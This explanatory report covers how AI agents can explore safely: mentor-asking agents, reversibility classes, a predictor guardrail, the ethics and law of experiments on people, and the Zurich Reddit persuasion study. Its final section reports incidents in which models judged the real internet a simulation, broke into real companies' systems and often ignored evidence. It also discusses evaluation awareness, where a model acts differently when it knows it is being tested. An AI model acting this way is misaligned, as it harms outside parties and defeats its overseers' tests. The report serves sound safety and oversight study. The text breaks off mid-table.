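Fiedler and colleagues suggest using two quantities that engineers more often know: the steepest rate L at which the result can change with the setting, and the largest possible measurement error E. If a tested setting gave a result y, a setting at distance D from it must give at least y − E − L × D. Suppose the greenhouse harvest changes by at most 2 kilograms per degree and the error is at most 1 kilogram. A measured harvest of 30 kilograms at 18 degrees then guarantees at least 30 − 1 − 2 × 2 = 25 kilograms at 16 degrees, which is just acceptable. At 15 degrees the guarantee falls to 23, so the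 agent may not try that temperature yet.

This works well for gradual effects, but many irreversible losses are sudden. A crop may survive at 3 degrees and die at −2. If L is large enough to allow for frost, the agent can hardly move from its starting point. If L is smaller than that, the guarantee fails to protect the crop from frost.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can also leave the exploring to somebody who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that does this. After a history h, it hands the next action to a mentor with probability q(h), and otherwise takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs:

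π(a | h) = q(h) × mentor(a | h) + (1 − q(h)) × best(a | h)

The probability q(h) rises with the information the agent expects to gain from watching the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that q(h) eventually falls to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. They tested Mentee in a simulated grid where, on average, one square in five held a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed about 7 percent of its steps to the mentor and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

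However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may still generalise badly and enter a trap, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim to guarantee its safety overall.

Plaut and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, arranged so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough steps the chance of avoiding a catastrophe goes to zero.

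They also give conditions under which asking does work. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn, and an action that the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent then asks whenever it is considering an action that it has not seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. Over time, both the added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to agents whose actions can permanently change their situation.

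The guaranteed progress is very slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, the bound on the added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/21), where T is the number of steps, so halving it takes about two million times as many steps. Real agents may learn much faster than this worst-case bound, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

A mentor who only approves an agent's experiments offers less protection than one who designs them. Cohen and colleagues note that people may never take some very dangerous series of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet may fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it.

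### Charging for lost options

Penalties for lost options need no list of dangerous actions. The idea is to charge the agent whenever it makes some future state of the world harder to reach. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite an example by Krakovna and colleagues called relative reachability. In its basic form, the agent's reward becomes

reward − w × average over states s of max(0, R₀(s) − R(s))

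where R(s) measures how easily the agent can still reach state s, R₀(s) measures how easily it could have done so if it had done nothing, and w is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a folder has ten files, each of which can be present or absent, for a total of 1,024 possible states. If the agent deletes a file that has no copy, it can never again reach the 512 states in which that file exists, so it receives a penalty of 0.5w. If it moves the file to a recycle bin instead, the penalty is almost zero.

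But the agent's penalty is the same 0.5w whether the file was a scratch note or the only record of a clinical trial, because the formula counts states and ignores their value. It also counts only the states that the agent's model represents. If an agent e-mails a confidential report to a customer and then deletes the message, every file can be back in its place, so a model of the folder alone would show no loss. And nobody could list all the states of a realistic computer system.

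### Reversibility classes

In their November 2026 paper, Waghmare and Sufi take the more practical approach of sorting actions in advance by whether the agent could undo them, instead of calculating what each action might destroy. The table applies their five classes to ordinary actions on a project's files and databases. The first, second and fourth actions use Git, a program that records successive versions of files.

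| Class | Action | Why it belongs there | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Viewing the changes selected for the next version | It only reads | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Saving a new version | The agent can return to the previous one | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | Creating a database table | Deleting the table may leave a small trace | Ask, or use an approved budget |
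| R3, hard to recover | Clearing the selection of changes | A partial selection may be hard to rebuild | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Overwriting database records | The old values are gone unless somebody saved them | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message to an outsider is therefore always R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards. For example, an agent that tests two wordings of an e-mail on customers is running an irreversible experiment.

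Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these actions and found that whether they could be undone depended on the circumstances. Undoing a saved version normally worked, but it lost information if Git was in the middle of merging two people's work. If a colleague had saved another version in the meantime, the undo command removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. Deleting a newly created table also erased a row that somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the beginning and the end would have missed the loss.

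Overwriting records, however, was reversible when the researchers had saved the old values first. An overseer can therefore make some experiments acceptable by requiring a confirmed backup before the agent acts, or by having it work on a copy, as with the slow web service. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which had earlier sorted agent actions into four similar classes, argues that a better model or prompt cannot make irreversible steps easier to undo. People have to change the tools or put those steps last.

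The labels are still drafts. Waghmare and Sufi's list covers 536 tools, with 333 in R0 and 115 in R4, and unlisted tools count as R4. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the list. Most of the others were higher than the list's, which suggests the list may be too lenient.

They also replayed recorded runs to see when the system would have stopped an agent to ask for approval. The version they tested also tracks what the agent has read, because reading a file is harmless until the agent sends its contents somewhere. In 29 runs where an attacker had hijacked the agent, the system would have stopped the harmful action every time, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have stopped it 18 times. But the whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. The classes did not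 reduce interruptions either. The system would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, nine more than under the simple rule.

Stopping an agent before irreversible actions can help even when nobody is attacking it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work in response. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced this over-correction by about 72 percent. A rule in the agent's instructions that required evidence reduced it by about 69 percent, but such a rule depends on the agent following it.

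### A predictor that proposes experiments

Classes work for familiar tools, but a new experiment may have effects that nobody has classified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI system that is not an agent for the assessment. This "Scientist AI" would have no goals and no memory between questions. It would develop competing explanations of the available data and use them to estimate the probability that a given statement is true.

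Such a system could support research in a cycle:

1. The predictor assigns a probability to each explanation of the data.
2. A generator proposes experiments, favouring those with a high expected information gain.
3. The predictor, acting as a guardrail, estimates the probability that each experiment would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules. It rejects those above a threshold and can refer doubtful cases to people.
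4. People run or simulate the remaining experiments and add the results to the data.

The design separates choosing an experiment from pursuing a particular outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for what happens in the world, so the agent might learn to hide a risk to get an experiment approved. Bengio and colleagues would instead train the predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing from misleading its users.

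The most serious objection is that some dangers cannot be predicted. The most informative experiments tend to have results that are hard to foresee, so estimates of their harm are likely to be the least reliable. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue that even a guardrail more powerful than the system it checks can miss dangerous proposals, and that sometimes the only way to find out how harmful an action is is to carry it out.

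Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a partial reply. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with staying silent. To let a serious harm through, a predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions. They prove a bound on the chance that training produces such a predictor:

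P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Before training begins, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would need many errors that fit together, and that C stays small because the training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. They have not measured R or C in a real system.

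This is a better answer to the worry that a predictor will deceive its users than to the worry that an honest one won't know enough. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. An honest predictor can at least report its uncertainty, and a cautious guardrail can then block the experiment. But a guardrail that does this whenever the predictor is uncertain will also block many of the most informative experiments.

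Results with existing models also suggest caution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested language-model agents that received predictions of their actions' consequences. Giving these predictions more influence did not steadily make the agents safer. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the extra checks could reduce the number of tasks completed. These agents did not use a Scientist AI, which nobody has fully built, so the study is stronger evidence against relying on today's predictors than against the proposal itself.

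People may also want an agent that runs the experiments itself. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio said he now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The proof in the 2026 paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor.

Even with accurate probabilities, a threshold for each experiment would not stop small risks from adding up. A safer approach would be to limit the total risk for the whole series and subtract each experiment's estimated risk when the guardrail approves it. The experiments would stop once the limit is used up, however informative the next one looks.

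## Deciding when an agent may experiment on people

A limit on the total risk of disaster would allow most experiments on people. An agent that sends customers two versions of a message is unlikely to cause a disaster, so its trials would use up almost none of the limit. But some of those customers get the worse version, and usually none of them know they are in a trial. Overseers need further rules for such experiments, and existing law supplies only some of those rules.

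### How an adaptive service becomes an experimenter

Companies that want a service to improve with use often use a bandit algorithm, which automatically balances exploring and exploiting. One common version serves people in batches, and after each batch it calculates how likely each option is to be the best and gives each option to that share of the next batch. *Machine learning methods re-engineer how we design* gives the example of an option with a 30 percent chance of being the best, which goes to 30 percent of people. If there are only two options, those people would probably be better off with the other one. The algorithm gives them this one to learn more about it, which makes them subjects of an experiment.

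Suppose a city's chatbot helps residents apply for help with their heating bills. With version A, 60 percent of residents finish the application, and with version B, 50 percent do, but nobody knows this yet. The chatbot serves 1,000 residents in five batches of 200. If every batch came out exactly as the true rates predict, the algorithm would assign version B as follows:

| Batch | Estimated chance that B is better | Residents who get B |
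|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 8% | 16 |
| 3 | 3% | 7 |
| 4 | 2% | 5 |
| 5 | 2% | 4 |
| Total | | 132 |

This results in about 13 fewer completed applications than giving everybody A. A fixed trial that split all 1,000 residents evenly would result in 50 fewer. But real batches vary by chance. In about 7 percent of runs, B would beat A in the first batch, and the algorithm would then give B to most of the second.

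Such trials involve very large numbers of people. By 2016 Google was running over 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers*, and a user of the Bing search engine was in about 15 experiments on any given day. Bandits also adjust trials continuously as they run. JustAI's *Bandits at fleet scale* describes a commercial service that chooses which e-mails and notifications to send to the users of other companies' apps, across hundreds of campaigns at once. The companies still write the candidate messages. A language-model agent could write them too, and then the first person to see a given version would be a user.

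The people who bear the burden of an experiment are often different from those who benefit from its results. In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm that chose which charity to show each participant based on their survey answers. They had to balance good outcomes for the participants against collecting data that would help choose charities for later people. In the heating example, a city that cared mostly about future residents would keep giving B to more people for longer, to be more certain of the answer.

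Some tests burden people but produce little useful information. BBC Science Focus' *Facebook is still experimenting on you in really strange ways, research claims* reports that in advertising tests on Facebook and Google, algorithms choose who sees each advert by predicting who will respond to it. The groups therefore differ from the start, as the patients in the clinic did, so the advertiser can't tell which advert works better.

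### When no person designs each trial

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) asked early on what changes when a system runs experiments on its users autonomously. They thought the question urgent because companies might use these systems in services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care. They organised their discussion around three principles: protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them and distributing that risk fairly. These principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, which a US national commission wrote as guidance for research on people (Collins, *Ethical principles for trial design*).

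Protecting people's autonomy usually means asking for their consent, which requires telling them what will happen to them. A researcher with two versions of a web page can describe both, but an agent that writes a new version every morning can't describe next week's versions today. Its users can agree at most to a range of changes, such as changes to wording but not to price. Bird and colleagues also point out that some of the usual safeguards are hard to apply to autonomous systems.

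People who do not want to consent to an experiment cannot always realistically leave. Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* describes gig workers who noticed that the platforms where they found jobs kept changing. Chatbots blocked their messages, so they could neither complain nor opt out. They began to see themselves as laboratory rats, and their income and well-being fell.

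Fair distribution is hard because an algorithm can burden a minority whether it learns about all residents together or about each group separately. Suppose 100 of the city's 1,000 residents use screen readers, and version A works for 30 percent of them while B works for 50 percent. A is still better on average across all residents, so an algorithm that ignores groups gives it to about 87 of the 100, and about 17 fewer of them finish their applications than if they had all used B. Learning about each group separately would reveal this, but the algorithm might need to give the worse version to 40 people in each group before it could be reasonably sure which is better. That is about 4 percent of the other 900 residents and 40 percent of the screen-reader users.

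*Ethical Bandits* (2017) uses click data from Yahoo to measure how much standard bandit algorithms can discriminate against minorities, and proposes randomly hiding sensitive information about users while the algorithm learns. This could stop an algorithm from singling out a group, but it would not help the screen-reader users when the algorithm already doesn't use information about who they are. An overseer would find that problem only by breaking down the results by group.

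Somebody also has to answer for the harm. In an ordinary trial, the researcher who designed it is responsible. With an autonomous system, nobody chose the version that a particular resident saw, but people did choose the goal, the range of permitted versions and when to switch the system on. It seems fair to hold them responsible for everything within that range. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor objects that much current regulation leaves safety to individual users, although they are the subjects of the experiment. She wants authorities to assign accountability formally.

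### Untested choices also expose people to harm

The city could avoid all of this by guessing which version is better instead of running a trial. Half the time, it would give B to all 1,000 residents and lose 100 applications. The average loss is 50 applications, the same as for the fixed trial and nearly four times that of the bandit in the table. The city would never find out whether it had guessed right, and it would not have asked the residents for consent either.

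A post from the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a health-law centre at Harvard, makes the general argument that testing A against B without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing A on everyone based on intuition. It uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to see risk and unequal power in experiments but not in untested innovations.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which Pearson Education gave some schools teaching software with encouraging messages and other schools the same software without them. The trial drew public criticism. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the trial, Pearson might well have followed its instincts and given everyone the worse version.

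Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to find out how common the objection is. In one, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. The director printed the precautions on doctors' badges in one version, put them on posters in another, and randomly assigned patients to one or the other in a third. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The researchers coded the written comments from four experiments. Among participants who read about a comparison, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy did, though nobody had asked for consent there either.

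It is unclear how much of this is dislike of experiments themselves, since people may object only to one of the options being tested. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) illustrates this with desserts. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 percent, but an experiment that assigns them at random is unacceptable to 60 percent. One of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios, about retirement plans, fits this pattern closely, with 19.4 percent objecting to each plan and 36.8 percent to the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, estimating how each person would have rated the option they liked least. The experiments scored 3.48 and the least-liked options 3.44, so this comparison showed no aversion to the experiments themselves.

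They thought that the other two scenarios had different faults. For instance, readers learn only from the description of the experiment that the hospital director withholds a possibly life-saving reminder from some patients, for no stated reason. The original team did not accept the criticism. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) replied in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* with further evidence that some people approve of both options and still object to comparing them.

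A 2023 replication did not settle the dispute over experiment aversion. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* presents it as a refutation. But Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, note that it reproduced the effect when it used the original materials. The effect weakened or vanished only in six further versions, which changed many things at once. The safest reading is that many people rate an experiment comparing two options below either option, and that much of this, perhaps most, is dislike of one of the options.

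That reading is useful to an overseer because it means that the way an experiment assigns people can't justify including an indefensible option. It also limits the argument for testing to options that could fairly have been given to everyone. The argument therefore allows the city to compare two honest versions of a form, but it doesn't allow an agent to try out a false claim on half its users.

### The Reddit persuasion experiment

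Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that 33 of the team's accounts posted. People designed the experiment, and language models wrote every comment.

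The models worked under three conditions. In one, they wrote general replies. In another, they tailored replies to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from the user's earlier posts. For the third, the researchers had trained a model on comments that had changed minds on the forum. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, a language model compared them until one was left, and the system posted that reply after a random delay.

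None of the Reddit users knew about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers defended themselves by saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked each comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful. The comments they approved included ones in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

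Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI claimed some identity for itself in 43 percent of the comments and referred to the identity of the user or a group in 46 percent. It cited outside sources such as laws or studies in three-quarters of them, and it disagreed with or corrected the user in 93 percent, often after conceding a point. Among the cues that encourage mental shortcuts, the most common was using a vivid case as evidence that something happens often, which the AI did in 44 percent of comments.

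A language model did the labelling, although two people checked a sample of the mental-shortcut labels and mostly agreed with them. The released data don't show which comment came from which condition, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the tailored replies were more manipulative. Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the comments with earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, not with human replies in the same threads. Even so, the count of invented identities is hard to dismiss, because any profession or personal history that software claims to have is invented.

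The existing safeguards did little. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice was not binding, and the team broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The prompt for inferring personal traits falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and added that the model need not worry about ethics. A model's caution can't protect people if an operator can turn it off with a false statement like this.

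The experiment had already finished when the team told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, although accounts of the case often say it was halted. The backlash after the moderators' announcement in April stopped only the publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and maintained that the risks were minimal and the insights important.

The researchers could have studied the question less intrusively. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without posting to anyone. A downloaded copy can't show whether a live user would change their mind, but a study of volunteers who knew they might be arguing with an AI would have come closer to showing that. The moderators also told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask beforehand.

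### Agents that recruit their own participants

In the Reddit case, people at least chose the question and the method. AI Village's *Research Robots* describes a project in which AI agents had to choose both. The project gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and told them to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Their first plan had 90 experimental conditions and required 126 participants to attend in person, although no physical site existed.

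The organisers stepped in because they worried that this design would promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents could provide. The agents then settled on an online survey about trust in AI recommendations. They recruited 39 people over two weeks but forgot to include the experimental condition, so they could not answer their question. Separately, GPT-5 drafted a survey that again promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, but never sent it to anyone.

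GPT-5's consent form would have misled participants even without any intent to deceive. Real consent forms usually mention payment and ethics approval, so a model that imitates them will probably mention both whether or not they exist. The models are now old, and newer ones probably wouldn't omit the experimental condition. But a fluent consent form doesn't show that anyone can keep its promises, so somebody has to check each promise before the form goes out.

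Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) described a more careful arrangement in *Closing the empirical loop*. They built a system of more than 50 cooperating agents that proposed hypotheses about visual memory and mental imagery, planned the studies, analysed the data and wrote three papers. One agent used a power calculation to set the number of participants in the first study at 288, and another wrote the code to recruit them through Prolific, an online service. Some of the researchers work for the company that owns the system.

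People kept control of what happened to the participants. The agents could use only two established tests and a questionnaire, for which the researchers had obtained ethics approval. The web page that delivered them included participant information and a consent form. The agents never had access to names or other identifying details. The system could have launched the study itself with a single command to Prolific, but the researchers checked the settings and launched it by hand. Two of them monitored messages from participants throughout.

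Only the first study collected new data, and the other two reused it. This avoided recruiting more people but left the third study with too little data. The agents calculated that it needed 566 people, and it had usable data from only 277, so its finding of negligible relationships is weaker than it looks. Wehr and colleagues put the computing cost at about $114 per study, compared with about $4,500 to pay the participants. If an agent can design a study for $114, ethics boards may soon face many more proposals than they can read. If a board approves a fixed set of procedures, as happened here, an agent can vary its hypotheses without a new review each time.

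### What the law covers

The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. They apply when an investigator gathers information about living people by intervening or interacting with them, or uses private information that identifies them. Unless the research is exempt, an institutional review board must approve it first. But the rules cover only research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports, or that an institution chooses to bring under them. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds the trial.

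A company that spends its own money to learn which message sells best will therefore usually fall outside the Common Rule. It receives no federal support, and it can say that it wants to learn about its own customers, not produce general knowledge. The same bandit, run on the same people, can count as research at a federally funded university. Even the hospital director's comparison of badges and posters might fall outside the rule because, as Meyer and colleagues note, hospitals often classify such work as quality improvement.

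Where the Common Rule applies, a review board can still waive consent. The main conditions are that the study carries no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and that waiving consent does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Researchers must also tell subjects about the study afterwards where appropriate. The Zurich team's argument that disclosure would have made its study unfeasible addresses only the second condition.

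The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems more than research. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It probably covers an agent that learns by trial how to keep a gambling addict betting, but probably not one that learns which wording makes shoppers spend five euros more.

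The Act also has rules for testing certain high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, on real people before the systems go on sale. The developer needs the national authority's approval of its testing plan and, in nearly all cases, the subjects' informed consent, which they can withdraw at any time. As adopted in 2024, the Act set these rules to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, including later dates for most duties on high-risk systems, so anyone planning such a test should check the text now in force.

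These testing rules cover a system only before it goes on sale or into service, but most experiments on users begin after that. A bandit algorithm, for example, learns while it is in use. Taylor describes software that companies treat as permanently unfinished so that they can keep observing its users. She also doubts whether Europe's "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under supervision, mean much for generative AI already built into everyday applications.

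### Consent, review or a ban

The law thus leaves many decisions to whoever deploys the agent. A workable procedure is to answer four questions, in order, before the agent starts:

1. **Would each option be acceptable if every user received it and knew how it worked?** If not, ban it. This excludes invented identities, false promises and attempts to find out which pressure a particular person can't resist. It also excludes any option with a real chance of serious, irreversible harm.
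2. **Could the worse option cost somebody more than a little time or convenience?** Money, health and work all count. So do attempts to change people's beliefs, the use of traits that the agent has inferred about them, and trials on children or on people who can't easily leave. Any of these calls for both consent and independent ethics review.
3. **Would asking for consent make the experiment impossible?** Then only the independent reviewers may waive it, on the conditions in the Common Rule, whether or not the law requires this. An operator who wants the results should not make that decision, and neither should the agent.
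4. **Is the experiment still within the range that people approved?** If so, a low-stakes trial needs only a notice that the service runs tests and an easy way to opt out. If the agent wants to go outside the range, it has to stop and ask.

To test two honest wordings of a delivery message, an agent would need only to tell people about the experiment and let them opt out. Telling people matters even when their consent is unnecessary. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* describes a survey on social-media experiments in which nearly 40 percent of users valued transparency above every other factor, including the purpose of the research.

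The heating-aid chatbot needs more safeguards, because a resident who gives up on the form may lose money. The city should have the trial reviewed, ask residents on the opening screen whether they will take part, and give the existing form to those who decline. The reviewers can also cap the number of residents who get the version that is doing worse, say at 150, and require separate results for screen-reader users.

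The Reddit experiment fails at the first question because it used invented identities. Even without them, it would need consent and review because it tried to change beliefs and used inferred traits. Wehr and colleagues' memory study passes. GPT-5's draft survey would have been stopped immediately because of what it promised, no matter how harmless its questions were.

These thresholds involve judgement, and some are stricter than the law. If they make experimenting too slow for a particular service, an overseer can widen the approved range after a few trials have gone well, which is much easier than asking people for consent after an experiment is over.

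## Handling an agent that tests whether its surroundings are real

Rules about experiments on customers or databases protect nobody if the agent thinks they are fictional. Developers train and test agents largely in simulated worlds, so an agent that reaches a real company's server may think it is part of an exercise. The agent can run experiments to test whether its surroundings are real or simulated. In 2026 a model at the AI company Anthropic did this at length, wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and attacked a real company.

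### Why an agent should check, and why that worries overseers

Suppose an agent in a security exercise can break into a server. Breaking in earns 1 point if the server belongs to the exercise, but loses 1,000 points for the harm done if it belongs to a real company. If the agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the server belongs to a company, its expected score from breaking in is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ −49 points, so it should leave the server alone. Breaking in is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1 in 1,000.

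A perfect test would let the agent go ahead in the 95 percent of cases where the server is part of the exercise and stop in the rest, so the test is worth 0.95 points. To lower the probability that the server is real from 5 percent to 1 in 1,000, an imperfect test must produce evidence that is about 50 times as probable in an exercise as on the real internet. The test should also be harmless if the surroundings turn out to be real. Reading a website's security certificate is harmless, but registering a false account to see whether the site rejects it is not.

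An agent that can tell exercises from reality is harder for an overseer to assess. It might behave well whenever it recognises an exercise and differently elsewhere, so practice runs might reveal little about how it behaves at work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, call a model's recognition that someone is testing it "evaluation awareness", and warn that it can stop the model's behaviour in tests from predicting its behaviour in use.

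The agent may be trying to find out whether its actions have real consequences or whether somebody is judging it. An agent that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, while one that thinks somebody is judging its caution may be more careful than usual.

### A replica of the whole internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, gave it access.

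One of the four cases involved an internal research model. It worked on its exercise as intended until the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model got onto the internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) running tests and trying to work out whether this internet was real.

The results were mixed. A certificate authority's digital fingerprint matched the genuine one, which pointed to the real internet. But a well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought too fast for a real round trip. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, with the date set in the future.

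The model then searched neighbouring machines for its target, assuming they were other competitors' targets, and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic investigated the model's reasoning by resampling, which means re-running it from a chosen point in the record of a run, often with edited evidence. When the researchers replayed the testing period, the model wrongly concluded that the internet was a simulation 75 percent of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

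A separate instance of the same model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, classified 66 percent of the items as signs of the real internet. During the incident, the model had classified only 31 percent that way, 38 percent as signs of a simulation, and 24 percent as ambiguous. It had taken no position on the rest.

Unlike the separate instance, the model had a prompt stating that it had no internet access, but this does not justify part of the gap. Under Bayes' rule, the prompt belongs in the prior and should not change which hypothesis a genuine certificate favours. Suppose an agent starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation and then gets seven independent results, each twice as probable on the real internet. It should now be 56 percent sure that the internet is real. If it uses its prior to dismiss each result as neutral, it stays 99 percent sure of a simulation however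 many results it gets.

The idea of a perfect replica makes this mistake easy. A replica that could imitate anything would produce the same results as the real internet, so no test could tell them apart. The model could treat any glitch as evidence for the replica and dismiss any genuine detail as good copying.

When questioned afterwards, the model at least partly acknowledged its bias every time, and in 28 percent of its answers it reversed its conclusion and said the internet was real. However, the question was leading, because it described the biased reading before asking about bias.

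### Stopping by luck

The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring in light of replays that began when it recognised the company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of them. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have had a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

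The model's belief about whether the situation was real clearly affected its behavior. It backed off in every replay when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and in none when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

Letting the model quit helped even more. In another set of replays, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if it could justify a belief that a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. When the replays started at the point where the model lost its target, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started later, while it was deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in 40 percent of them. The offer worked best before the model had put effort into another route.

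Another of the four incidents shows what can happen when an agent can't abort an exercise. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another mistake in the set-up. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in between it broke into an outsider's machine.

### When evidence does not change the action

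Claude Mythos 5, a model of similar ability, never ran systematic tests. It planned to publish a malicious package in a public software registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package ended up on 15 real systems, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model noted early that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A model's knowledge stops when its training data ends, so a correct date can look wrong to it.

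Separate instances of Mythos 5 interpreted 79 percent of the outputs the model had received during its run as signs of real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1 percent of its actions. It could recognise a real system but seldom did so while pursuing its plan.

In resampling from just before the model committed to the plan, stronger evidence that its surroundings were real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It still acted outside its permitted area in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. A reality test is useful to an agent only if the result can change what the agent does.

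In one replayed exchange, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to at most 1 or 2 percent. With the figures in the example above, even a 1 percent chance would be ten times too high to justify going ahead. Only a label stating that the host was live on the public internet reliably kept the model from its original route. Even with that label, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

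Claude Opus 4.7 came across a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and recognised, without needing a reality test, that the company was real. It attacked anyway because it assumed that the organisers had included the company in the exercise. In replays, a registration record showing that the business was years old made no difference to how often the model acted against the site. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate from about 69 to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

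| Model | Did it test whether the internet was real? | Evidence it read as real during the run | Evidence a separate instance read as real | What stopped it in every replay |
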